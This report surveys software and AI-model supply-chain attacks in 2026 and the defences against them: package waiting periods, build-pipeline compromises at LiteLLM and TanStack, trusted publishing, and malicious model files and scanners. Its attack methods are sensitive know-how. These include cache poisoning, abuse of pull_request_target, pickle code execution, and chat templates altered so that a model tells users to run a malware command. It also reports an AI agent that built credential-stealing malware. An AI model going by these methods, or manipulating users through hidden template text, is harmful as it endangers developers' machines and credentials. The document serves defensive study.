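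Recent attacks on widely used packages tend to be much shorter. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight had windows of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have avoided them. Ten is a small sample, and well-known attacks may be the ones that people noticed quickly. Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, used a larger source, GitHub's database of security warnings, to compare detection times with download figures. He recommends waiting eight days, which he says would have "little to no negative impact on developers".

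The evidence for a one-day wait is less exact. pnpm's developers write that registries remove the malicious versions within an hour in most such attacks, so a one-day wait would avoid most of them. It would have avoided both the agent-framework and Tensorlake attacks. Waiting seven days instead of one helps against attacks that scanners miss at first, so a week is the better choice for routine updates. Neither wait does much against a lookalike package that has been on the registry for months.

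#### What the tools do by default

The defaults changed quickly in 2026. Mansharof (2026), in *ARTIFACTORY*, compared the JavaScript installers, and *Package managers need to cool down* covers the others.

| Tool | Waiting period by default |
|---|---|
| npm 12 (JavaScript) | None; the user can set one |
| pnpm 11 (JavaScript) | One day |
| Recent versions of Yarn 4 (JavaScript) | One day |
| pip, uv and Poetry (Python) | None; the user can set one |
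| Dependabot (update bot) | Three days, except for security updates |
| Renovate (update bot) | Three days for npm packages, in its recommended settings |
| Snyk (update bot) | 21 days, which users can't change |

The main Python installers therefore offer no protection until someone turns it on. In uv, a developer can do this by adding `exclude-newer = "7 days"` to the settings.

Before Dependabot had a default waiting period, few projects set one. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found one in 135 of 1,462 popular repositories by the end of April 2026. Of the general delays these projects had set, 64.3% were seven days. None of the 135 had abandoned the feature completely, so its drawbacks appear tolerable.

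A setting can also fail without anyone noticing. *This week in package management* (2026) describes a developer who had set a waiting period, but whose version of pnpm was too old to recognise the setting and let through a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. Even current versions of pnpm don't strictly enforce the waiting period by default. If pnpm selects a version that is too new, it adds that version to its list of exceptions and continues, according to the release notes in *npm pnpm 11.1.3*. A stricter mode is available.

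Another weakness is that dates are less reliable for components that come directly from source repositories than for packages from PyPI and npm, which record the upload time themselves. For add-ons that run in GitHub's build service, Dependabot measured a version's age from the date of the code change instead of the release date, so a version released yesterday could appear to be 100 days old.

A waiting period also breaks some builds. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes a build that failed because an indirect dependency, caniuse-lite, was about four hours old. That package gets a new version almost every day. The rule may also delay a company's own internal packages by a day unless the company exempts them.

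### Urgent fixes, and who installs first

The most serious objection to waiting is that it delays security fixes, and a week is a long time when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Most tools therefore allow exceptions. Dependabot's security updates skip the wait, and Kochan explains in *pnpm 11.0* that pnpm's repair command exempts the first fixed version of each package with a published warning. Exceptions are safest when they require a published warning and cover only one version. Otherwise an attacker could skip the wait by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix.

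Fixes that maintainers release without warning will still arrive late, but this is usually a smaller risk than installing malicious code. Many accidental flaws are hard to exploit, as He and colleagues point out, while malicious code can do damage as soon as it runs.

Waiting before installing a new release can still help if everybody does it, because security companies examine releases without waiting for customers to install them. In an attack on packages from the software company SAP, StepSecurity detected the compromise within minutes of the first malicious upload. It credits two tools, one that uses AI to analyse packages and one that monitors builds while they run. The second tool depends on someone running the code, so there is some truth in the objection that somebody has to install a release before anyone can find out that it is malicious. If everyone waited a week, companies would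 probably detect some attacks later, and attackers would have more reason to write code that passes automated checks.

### Turning off install scripts

Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the developer has approved them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that approvals are saved in the project's configuration, where colleagues can review them. Version 12 also blocks dependencies that come directly from source repositories or web addresses, unless the developer allows them. pnpm began blocking install scripts by default in January 2025. Under either default, Tensorlake's script could have run only in projects that had already approved it.

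Turning install scripts off by default causes problems for packages that need them, such as those that compile code or download a browser for testing. Gooding (2026) notes in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* that npm skips an unapproved script with a warning and reports a successful installation. The program may fail later, when it tries to load a part that npm never compiled. A stricter setting stops the installation instead, which is better for build pipelines. The approval command lists what each script would execute, but it doesn't show which files the script reads or whether it contacts the internet.

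Blocking install scripts defends against a common method of attack. According to Gooding, almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) likewise found that installation was the most common trigger for malicious code on PyPI. But attackers can use other triggers. Microsoft's *Unpacking AsyncAPI npm supply chain compromise import time payload delivery* (mid-July 2026) analyses malware that ran when a program loaded the infected package, so blocking install scripts made no difference. It would not have stopped agent-framework's startup file either.

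### An internal mirror

A company can also run its own package server and allow installations only from there. Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that makes development environments, recommended this in comments to Help Net Security after the agent-framework attack. The server, or mirror, holds only copies of versions that someone has approved. This protects against all three routes. Lookalikes aren't on the server, private names can't clash with public ones if the server is the only source, and new releases can't be installed until someone approves them.

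It also takes the most work of these defences, because someone has to run the server and answer requests. If approval takes too long, developers will look for ways around it. For a company as small as the furniture assistant's developer, a lock file and a seven-day wait provide much of the benefit with far less work.

Mirrors can also keep malicious packages after the public registry has deleted them. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) searched 23 public mirrors for packages that registries had removed and found some still available. A company's mirror therefore has to check for removals as well as new versions. The company should also delete malicious versions from the temporary copies on its build machines.

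### Builds with little to steal

The remaining defences are meant for when a bad package gets through. Paulsen advises deleting each build's environment afterwards, using credentials that expire within an hour, and blocking outbound connections to any address not on an approved list.

Short-lived credentials help less than they seem to if malware can send them out immediately or use the build machine to request more. The agent-framework malware tried both. The step that installs packages should therefore not be able to request cloud tokens. It should also run on a different machine from the step that publishes the product, because the malware read the settings of other running programs. Separating the two steps makes builds slower and more complicated to set up. A bad package in the furniture assistant's build would then be able to read the source code but not the keys to the refund tool.

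Restricting outbound connections would have worked well against agent-framework, which sent everything to a single address that few builds need to contact. It would have worked less well against the Tensorlake malware, because if that couldn't reach its own server, it put the encrypted data in a public repository on GitHub, which many build pipelines need to reach. The approved list also takes work to maintain, since a build fails whenever a legitimate download moves to a new address.

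## Protecting the systems that build and publish software

A developer who installs packages carefully still relies on the people who publish them. Several of the largest attacks of 2026 went through a publisher's build pipeline. These pipelines attract attackers because they run a lot of code from outside the project and can publish software under the project's name. The furniture assistant's developer has a pipeline too, and the shop installs whatever it produces.

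### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM connects applications to models from many companies, so a server that runs it usually holds keys for several AI services. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month. The March attack on LiteLLM started in Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security that many build pipelines run to look for known flaws.

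*Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) reports that the attackers abused an automated job in Trivy's repository. On 19 March they used one of the project's service accounts to publish an infected version of the scanner. *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (BoostSecurity, 2026) reports that they also moved 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build service, so a pipeline that requested an older version by its label would have received the infected one.

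LiteLLM's pipeline always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking its hash, and the scanner could read the project's secrets, including a token for publishing on PyPI. On 24 March the attackers used this token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which stole credentials from the machines that ran them. PyPI accepted the uploads because the token was genuine. The malicious code was not in LiteLLM's public source code, so nobody could have found it by reading the source.

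Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are more reliable because it hosted and quarantined the files. Willison (2026) publicised a lower count of 46,996 downloads, but it covers only a 46-minute window.

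PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time took the latest version. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, were not affected because the image used specific versions rather than the latest ones, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). A token exposed through Trivy also let the attackers infect telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, and the infected version was available for three hours and 42 minutes.

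In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack. It linked the data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, Help Net Security reports. A domain's presence in the archive suggests that the company had credentials to replace, but doesn't prove that anyone broke into its network.

Researchers attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP. By late March its campaign had lasted a month and reached GitHub's build add-ons, Docker Hub, npm, PyPI and a registry of extensions for code editors. Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs told ITPro that the group targets security tools because they run in places that hold valuable credentials.

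### TanStack, May 2026

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications, one of which is downloaded more than 12 million times a week. Unlike LiteLLM in March, the project had no stored publishing token to steal. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that every maintainer also used two-factor authentication. Even so, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes on 11 May.

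The attackers began by proposing a change to TanStack's code, which anyone can do in an open-source project. TanStack's pipeline automatically ran a job on the proposal with some of the privileges given to the project's own code. That job could write to a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse to save time. The attackers put altered files in the cache and waited for a genuine release. When the release job loaded those files, the attackers' code took the job's short-lived publishing identity. Rapid7 (2026) notes that the publishing workflow was unmodified, so npm received what looked like an ordinary TanStack release.

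The security company Wiz attributed this attack to TeamPCP as well, with high confidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026) reports that the same wave reached AI packages on PyPI, including version 2.4.6 of Mistral AI's official Python package. LiteLLM was unaffected this time because it calls Mistral's service directly and doesn't install that package. The TanStack attack also reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The security company Mandiant later found no evidence that the attackers had altered the code Grafana ships to its users.

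### How malicious packages spread themselves

Attackers use stolen publishing tokens to infect more packages, which steal more tokens. A self-spreading package, or worm, does this automatically, as the Tensorlake malware tried to do. Aikido's *Popular code generator for TanStack Query hit by supply chain worm* describes one from August 2026 that spread to every package the victim maintained.

The number of infected packages can grow very fast. The attack on AntV, a collection of JavaScript packages for charts and diagrams, involved 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, or about two per package. The TanStack attackers also published two versions of each package. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) traces an August wave across hundreds of packages to a single compromised GitHub account.

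Whether a worm grows or dies out depends on how many new packages each infected package leads to. A rough estimate is

R = n × p × k

Here n is the number of machines that install the infected version before the registry removes it, p is the share of those machines with a credential that can publish other packages, and k is the average number of packages each of those credentials can publish. Suppose 500 machines install each infected version, one in 500 has a publishing credential, and each credential covers three packages. Then R is 3, and the number of infected packages grows from one to 364 after five rounds. If maintainers remove three-quarters of those credentials, R falls to 0.75 and the attack infects about four packages on average before it stops.

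The formula helps compare defences, although it ignores overlaps between victims and the numbers are invented. Waiting periods and fast removal reduce n. Replacing stored tokens reduces p, and limiting each token to one package reduces k. These defences can stop a worm without working perfectly, as long as they bring R below 1.

### Fixed versions for build tools

The advice to fix package versions also applies to the tools in a build pipeline, which teams easily overlook because these tools never become part of the product. The furniture assistant's lock file might cover every Python package while the pipeline still downloads the latest release of a scanner.

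Version labels, or tags, aren't enough for add-ons to GitHub's build service, because the owner of an add-on can move a tag to different code. A commit hash always identifies the same code. The two lines below use an invented add-on:

```
uses: oakscan/check@v2
uses: oakscan/check@4f1c…
```

The first line gets whatever v2 currently points to, and the second gets the same files every time. Moving the tags on Trivy's add-on would not have affected pipelines that identified it by commit hash. PyPI recommends commit hashes for this reason, along with a lock file for any Python packages the pipeline uses. It also recommends Zizmor, a tool that checks GitHub pipelines for insecure settings.

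An add-on fixed to one version can still download something that isn't, such as the latest version of the scanner it runs. Each add-on's downloads are therefore worth checking, at least for the few add-ons that run near credentials. Build tools also need updates, and a team that changes the version numbers by hand will probably fall behind. An update bot that waits before adopting new releases solves most of that problem.

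LiteLLM could have prevented the March attack either by pinning its version of Trivy or by running the scanner without access to the publishing token. The second measure is more robust because it also works if the pinned version is malicious.

### Keeping untrusted code away from the release

When someone outside a project proposes a change, GitHub's ordinary trigger for testing it withholds the project's secrets. Another trigger, pull_request_target, runs jobs with the project's own rights. It has legitimate uses, such as labeling proposals, but is dangerous if the job also runs code from the proposal. The attackers used it against both Trivy and TanStack, and PyPI advises maintainers to avoid it altogether. PyPI also warns that text from outsiders, such as a proposal's title, can end up inside a command, so pipelines should treat it strictly as data.

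Caches need the same separation because they can carry files from an untrusted job to a trusted one. After the attack, TanStack removed the caches from the affected workflows and stopped using pull_request_target, according to VPNCentral's *TanStack npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack Targeting CI Credentials*. It also pinned every build add-on to a commit hash. Builds take longer without a cache, but most projects test far more often than they release, so they can use the cache for tests and skip it for releases.

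Masiero reports in *After cyberattacks* that TanStack also considered accepting proposals only by invitation. That would reduce the risk, but it would also turn away outside volunteers who fix bugs, and open-source projects depend on them. A project can probably stay open to everyone if proposed code runs without access to secrets and can't write to anything that a release uses.

For the furniture assistant, the developer could divide the pipeline like this:

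| Job | Code it runs | Credentials it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Proposed changes and their dependencies | None |
| Scan | A fixed version of the scanner | Permission to read the source |
| Build | Reviewed code and locked dependencies, without a shared cache | Permission to read the source |
| Publish | One upload tool, at a fixed version | A short-lived publishing identity, after approval |

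Each job should run on a fresh machine. The publishing job receives the finished file, checks its hash and uploads it without running any of the product's code. This keeps a malicious dependency away from the publishing identity, but the dependency can still alter the product during the build. At TanStack, a separate publishing job would have protected the identity, but the altered cache could still have put malicious code into the packages. The build job therefore needs as much protection from outside code as the publishing job.

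### Trusted publishing

On PyPI, trusted publishing replaces the stored token in five steps:

1. A maintainer tells PyPI once which repository and which workflow file may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed statement that names the repository and the workflow.
3. PyPI checks the signature and compares both names with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, PyPI issues a short-lived token for that package.
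5. The workflow uploads the release.

Trusted publishing would have made the March attack on LiteLLM harder because it uses short-lived tokens, which have to be used almost immediately. The attackers could have used the token they stole weeks later. Both LiteLLM and telnyx switched to trusted publishing after the attack. It also lets users notice when a release arrives by some other route.

Even with this arrangement, someone who controls a developer's GitHub account may be able to publish malware. They could change the workflow or start a release, and PyPI would then issue a token as usual. TanStack's attackers didn't even need a developer's account, because they ran code inside the release job. None of the maintainers of Mozilla.ai's own model-connecting package has a PyPI token, but *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* overstates the protection this gives when it concludes that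 nobody can use a compromised developer account to publish malware.

With trusted publishing, a package's security therefore depends on the repository and its pipeline instead of a token. This is still an improvement, because a pipeline has access rules and logs, while anyone who copies a stored token can use it from anywhere. But maintainers who switch need to protect their GitHub accounts at least as well as they protected the token. PyPI recommends hardware security keys, which users can't be tricked into giving away on a fake login page.

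Maintainers also have to delete the old tokens. If they leave one active, an attacker who finds it can still publish without going through the pipeline.

### What a provenance record proves

Provenance records come with different degrees of assurance. The most widely used scale is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation. It has four build levels:

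| Level | What it requires | What it mainly protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build 1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version |
| Build 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| Build 3 | A build service that also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the project's build steps | Tampering during the build |

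The levels measure how hard it is to forge the record or interfere with the build from outside. A package built from malicious source code can still reach Build 3, because the build service records which source it used but doesn't check whether that source is safe.

TanStack's infected packages carried valid Build 3 records, according to StepSecurity, because they came from the project's real pipeline, and a record can't show whether the pipeline was behaving as intended. The isolation that Build 3 requires had also failed. SLSA's rules for that level forbid one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, and the attackers did almost exactly that. The signature was genuine, and a user who checked the record had no way to see the failure.

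TanStack was not the only case. On 28 August an attacker published ten malicious versions of a code generator for web applications, all with valid provenance, as Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports.

Provenance is more useful when users check that the record contains what they expect. In LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, the project's pipeline built and signed the malicious release, but the build records for its Docker image gave the source as Berri-AI/litellm. The genuine repository is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. A program that required the exact repository name would have rejected the image even though its signature was valid.

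| Attack | How the release reached the registry | What a check of the record could have found |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | With a stolen token, outside the pipeline | Probably nothing, because LiteLLM had not yet adopted trusted publishing |
| TanStack, May | Through the genuine pipeline, with altered files | Nothing wrong |
| LiteLLM, October | Through the genuine pipeline, from a lookalike repository | The wrong source |

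Comparing a package's contents with its public source code would have worked better in these cases. Mozilla.ai recommends unpacking a release and comparing it with the source for the same version. Both of LiteLLM's malicious releases contained code that its public source did not. TanStack's packages had gained a 2.3-megabyte file, which would also have stood out. The method fails if the attacker changes the source itself, as at Tensorlake, and it takes more work for packages that contain compiled code. A maintainer can automate the comparison and run it just before publishing, on a machine that the build pipeline doesn't control.

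### A second person's approval

GitHub can hold a release until a second person approves it, so one stolen account is not enough to publish. PyPI recommends this setting to maintainers who use trusted publishing. It adds a few minutes to each release, and it does not help the many packages that have only one maintainer.

After March, LiteLLM adopted unusually strict release protections. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists a private repository for releases, trusted publishing, signed Docker images and an approval account tied to one laptop in the office among the new defences. On 21 October, an attacker got past all of them and published version 1.107.0, which was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads.

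Early coverage repeated LiteLLM's first theory, that the attacker had exploited a recently patched flaw and found tokens in log files. The company replaced this account two days later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), by the company's security director and a colleague, traces the attack to 27 May, when someone accidentally published the master key to an internal platform on which AI agents proposed code changes. The team noticed, removed the file from view and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled this one. The attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after it was published.

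The agents needed only permission to propose changes, but the platform held a token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker could use it to control every repository. The attacker then ran jobs that collected more secrets from the build pipelines, including two engineers' tokens.

The approval rules did cause the attacker some trouble. The attacker first failed to get a change to the release process through normal review, because few people could approve changes there. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the protections off, which was more likely to attract attention. By chance, LiteLLM had also relaxed its rule about the office laptop that week to ship bug fixes more often, and any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it.

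Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the laptop rule anyway. An attacker who takes over an account that can change an approval rule can get around the rule, so organisations should keep owner rights on accounts that nobody uses for daily work and alert several people whenever someone weakens a release rule. The second approval should require something a thief can't copy from a server, such as a physical security key. The tokens from GitHub's command-line tool didn't meet that test, because GitHub treats anyone holding one as having already passed the second login check.

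The mistake with the agents may be the easiest one for the furniture assistant's developer to repeat. A coding agent that proposes changes should have its own account, with access to one repository and no permission to approve or release anything. If someone steals its token, they can propose a bad change, but a person still has to accept it.

The October attack also shows why several people need emergency access to each registry. PyPI had frozen the release by 13:23, but the infected Docker images stayed available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the staff who could remove them.

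On 15 November, LiteLLM replaced the stored key it used to sign Docker images with keyless signing, which ties each signature to the identity of its pipeline. A thief can no longer steal the key and sign files elsewhere, but this change would not have stopped the October release, which the pipeline itself signed. As of late October, nobody had established a link between this attack and TeamPCP, according to Ankura (2026).

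### What the registries changed

Each package infected in the TanStack attack listed an extra dependency that came directly from a source repository and ran a script during installation. In July, two months after the attack, npm 12 began blocking such dependencies and installation scripts by default. Users of older versions are still exposed to both.

PyPI relies more on fast removal. Users create about 700 to 800 new projects on it every day, too many for its small staff to review by hand. It therefore gives extra weight to reports from trusted security researchers and automatically quarantines a package after enough of them. In March, this system took almost two hours from the first report to quarantine the telnyx package.

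These changes make malware easier to contain. But neither PyPI nor npm compares a package with its public source before people can install it, so a malicious release from a genuine pipeline can still reach users until someone reports it.

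## Obtaining and loading a model file

Loading a model can run code on a developer's machine. Files in some formats contain commands that the computer carries out while opening them. Even a model in a safer format often comes with scripts and settings that can run code. Developers expect a software package to run code, but many think of a model file as plain data, like a photo.

### Why opening a pickle file can run code

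A model's makers share it as a file, from which the user's software rebuilds the model. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formats that store only data in fixed fields from formats, such as pickle, that store instructions for rebuilding the model.

A pickle file is a series of small commands that Python carries out in order. Most are routine, such as creating a list and adding numbers to it. Others import a function from a Python library on the machine and call it with values from the file. Legitimate model files need this, for example to create the object that will hold the weights. An attacker can instead name a function that starts other programs, and Python will call it. This can happen before the user has given the model any input.

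Safetensors, the most common alternative, avoids the problem by leaving out commands. A header lists the name, size and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The software only has to copy them into memory.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. File names don't reliably show which models use pickle, because PyTorch and other tools can pack pickle data inside an archive with a different extension.

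### What a safer format leaves open

A file format that contains no commands is much safer, but it protects only the step of reading the weights. It can't reveal a backdoor in the weights, and the other files in the repository need their own checks.

Many new models include components that the standard loading library doesn't support yet, so their makers ship Python code with the weights. In Hugging Face's transformers library, users allow this code to run by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms. An attacker can copy a legitimate model, change its code and upload the result as an improved version, or hijack the account of a well-known publisher. Because the library fetches the latest version by default, a developer may run code that has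 changed since they reviewed it.

Configuration files tell the library which code to load. On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog found a credential stealer on Hugging Face disguised as a fine-tuned Llama model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the model's configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python files, which would run before the library read any weights if the user had allowed custom code. An AI agent had built and uploaded the model, and in its first test the malware stole and published the agent's own keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

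A newer way to attack through a model file is to use its chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads and can add text that the user never sees. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models in GGUF, a data-based format popular for running models on personal computers. Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of them, though the number of people affected may be lower.

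In two of the models, the attacker had hidden a Windows remote-control program after the weights, where software that runs models doesn't read. Opening the file was harmless. Later the attacker changed the chat templates so that the model would begin its answers with a command for the user to run, and that command started the hidden program. The safetensors format would have blocked this method of hiding the program, because its loader rejects files with extra data at the end. But safetensors models also have chat templates, in a separate file, so developers should read the template before using a model and check it again after every update.

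Safe loading also depends on the software that opens the file. Keras, a library for building models, has a "safe mode" meant to keep model files from running code. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, describe a flaw disclosed in 2025 that let a malicious file run code despite this mode. Hugging Face added a rule to detect such files, but other scanners on its hub still missed them weeks later. A developer who relies on a safe format also has to keep the loading library up to date.

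### The fake privacy filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). The genuine repository is openai/privacy-filter. On 7 May the AI security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the malware worked.

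The attacker had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was in the instructions, which told users to download the repository and run a script. The script first printed fake training output to look like a normal loader. On Windows, it then fetched and ran a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and files with server credentials. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran it to wipe the machine instead of trying to clean it.

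The malicious code was in a script beside the weights, so checking the weights would not have helped. Pinning the repository to one version would not have been enough either, because the script got its commands from a public text-sharing site, where the attacker could change the malware without touching the repository. The clearest warning sign was the request to run a script at all, since users can load most models through a standard library.

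The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, numbers that HiddenLayer considers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Two weeks earlier, another account had uploaded six other repositories with nearly the same script, using names that resembled those of popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

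If a hub lets new users register the names of deleted accounts, an attacker can also take over a genuine repository's name by recreating it, as with a deleted PyPI project. Requesting a specific commit hash protects against this, because the new repository won't contain the old commit unless its files are identical. If the commit is missing, the download fails, which is inconvenient but safe.

### Three ways of checking a file

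Most model scanners read a file without loading it and check it against a deny-list of functions known to be dangerous. This is fast, but Python has many functions that can do the same job as a listed one, so an attacker can use one that isn't on the list. These scanners also flag harmless models that use a listed function.

An allow-list permits only functions that are known to be necessary and blocks everything else, so an attacker can't substitute an unlisted function for a blocked one. PickleBall, a research tool, builds such lists from the source code of the library that made the model. It stopped all 84 malicious models in its test but failed to load 51 of 252 harmless ones (20%), including most of the YOLO models, which detect objects in images. A developer who needs one of the blocked models may turn the protection off. PyTorch's standard loader now uses an allow-list by default.

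The remaining method is to run the model in isolation and watch what it does. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built ModelShield, which loads the model, gives it a sample input and records its requests to the operating system. The tool looks for harmful sequences, such as reading a credential file and then sending data to an outside address. How the attacker disguised the code doesn't matter, because the code still performs the same actions.

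Ali and Case compared the tools on the PickleBall test set and on malicious models that ModelShield had found on Hugging Face:

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Good models flagged or blocked (of 252) | Share found of 41 on Hugging Face | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Deny-list | 9 | 16 | 29% | 2.3 seconds |
| PickleScan | Mainly a deny-list | 5 | 16 | 56% | 0.07 seconds |
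| Fickling | Allow-list | 82 | 252 | 80% | 0.06 seconds |
| ModelAudit | Deny-list and other checks | 2 | 91 | 93% | 2.5 seconds |
| PickleBall | Allow-list while loading | 0 | 51 | Not tested | Not given |
| ModelShield | Observation | 37 | 0 | 100% | 12.3 seconds |

Fickling did badly on the test set mainly because it couldn't read the archives that PyTorch uses. ModelShield's 37 misses overstate its weakness, since 23 of those models ran but did only harmless things, such as printing a message. Another nine needed Windows or packages that the test machine lacked. The Windows gap matters because the fake privacy filter's malware ran only on Windows. Watching a model run can also miss code that waits for a certain date or input. HiddenLayer found that the privacy filter's malware checked for signs that it was running in a test environment.

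The 41 models come from a scan of 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, with 105,000 on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. All 41 were on Hugging Face. Ali and Case class two as real-world malware. One gave the attacker remote control of the victim's machine, and users downloaded it 108 times in the three days before ModelShield found it. Its description gave the model's size as about 300 megabytes, but the weights file was only 10 kilobytes, so checking the file size would have exposed it.

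ModelShield's 100% in the table is inflated because the list contains only models that ModelShield detected. In a fairer check on 10,000 models, Ali and Case ran all four existing scanners and examined every file that any of them flagged. Eight of these files were malicious, and ModelShield had detected five of them.

### Hiding and detection

Scanner makers can add each new trick to their rules, but attackers can test a file against the public scanners before uploading it. In July 2026, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun showed in *ShadowPickle* that new ways of hiding code in pickle files could get past ten scanners and the checks of four model hubs. The strongest version avoided detection 63% of the time across the scanners. It also got past PyTorch's restricted loader, which they believe nobody had done before. They proposed fixes that improve the loader and one of the scanners, but the results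 don't suggest that any one scanner or loader is enough.

Defenders have also made progress. Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner that works through a pickle file's commands without running the dangerous ones, then judges whether their use makes sense for a model. In October 2026 they reported that it caught all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of 959 good ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, had wrongly flagged 25.1% of the good models in an earlier part of the study. DITTO's perfect detection result is still statistically compatible with missing about 3% of similar attacks, and new attacks may differ from those in the test.

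Digregorio and colleagues recommend combining the methods. Fast scanners reject known attacks, restricted loaders block many dangerous functions, and observation can catch new attacks. A developer's simplest additional defense is to avoid pickle, which makes most of these attacks and defenses irrelevant.

### Why most alarms are false

Malicious models are rare, so even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when it checks a whole hub. Suppose a scanner catches 93% of malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. The 1% is an assumption, and a generous one compared with most of the tools above. Among the 105,000 Hugging Face models in Ali and Case's scan, it would catch 38 of the 41 malicious ones and also flag about 1,050 of the 104,959 others. That makes about 1,090 alarms, and only 3.5% of them are real:

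38 / (38 + 1,050) ≈ 3.5%

The result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. The last row uses the rate of ModelScan and PickleScan on the PickleBall test set.

| Good models wrongly flagged | Total alarms | Real ones | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 140 | 38 | 27% |
| 1% | About 1,090 | 38 | 3.5% |
| 6.3% | About 6,700 | 38 | 0.6% |

Actual results are similar. When Ali and Case checked 10,000 models, the four scanners together flagged 565, of which eight (1.4%) were malicious.

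Scans of model files raise so many false alarms that users have good reason to ignore the warnings. In the popular repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, Hugging Face had labelled about a third of the scanned pickle files "caution" and 21 files "unsafe". Qin and colleagues counted all 21 "unsafe" labels as false alarms.

False alarms are less of a problem for a small company because it checks so few models. If the furniture assistant's developer tries 20 models a year, a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag about one every five years. Even at 6.3%, it would wrongly flag little more than one a year. The developer can therefore reject or properly investigate every file the scanner flags.

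A clean result is also useful evidence, but how useful depends on the scanner's detection rate. Before any check, about one in 2,600 of the Hugging Face models was malicious. Among models that pass a scanner with a 93% detection rate, about one in 35,000 is malicious, compared with about one in 3,600 if the detection rate is 29%. A model from a new account with no history is presumably riskier than these averages.

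### Flagged models in use

Warnings have little effect if developers don't see them when they write code. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public database of model security problems had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one of 5,040 repositories.

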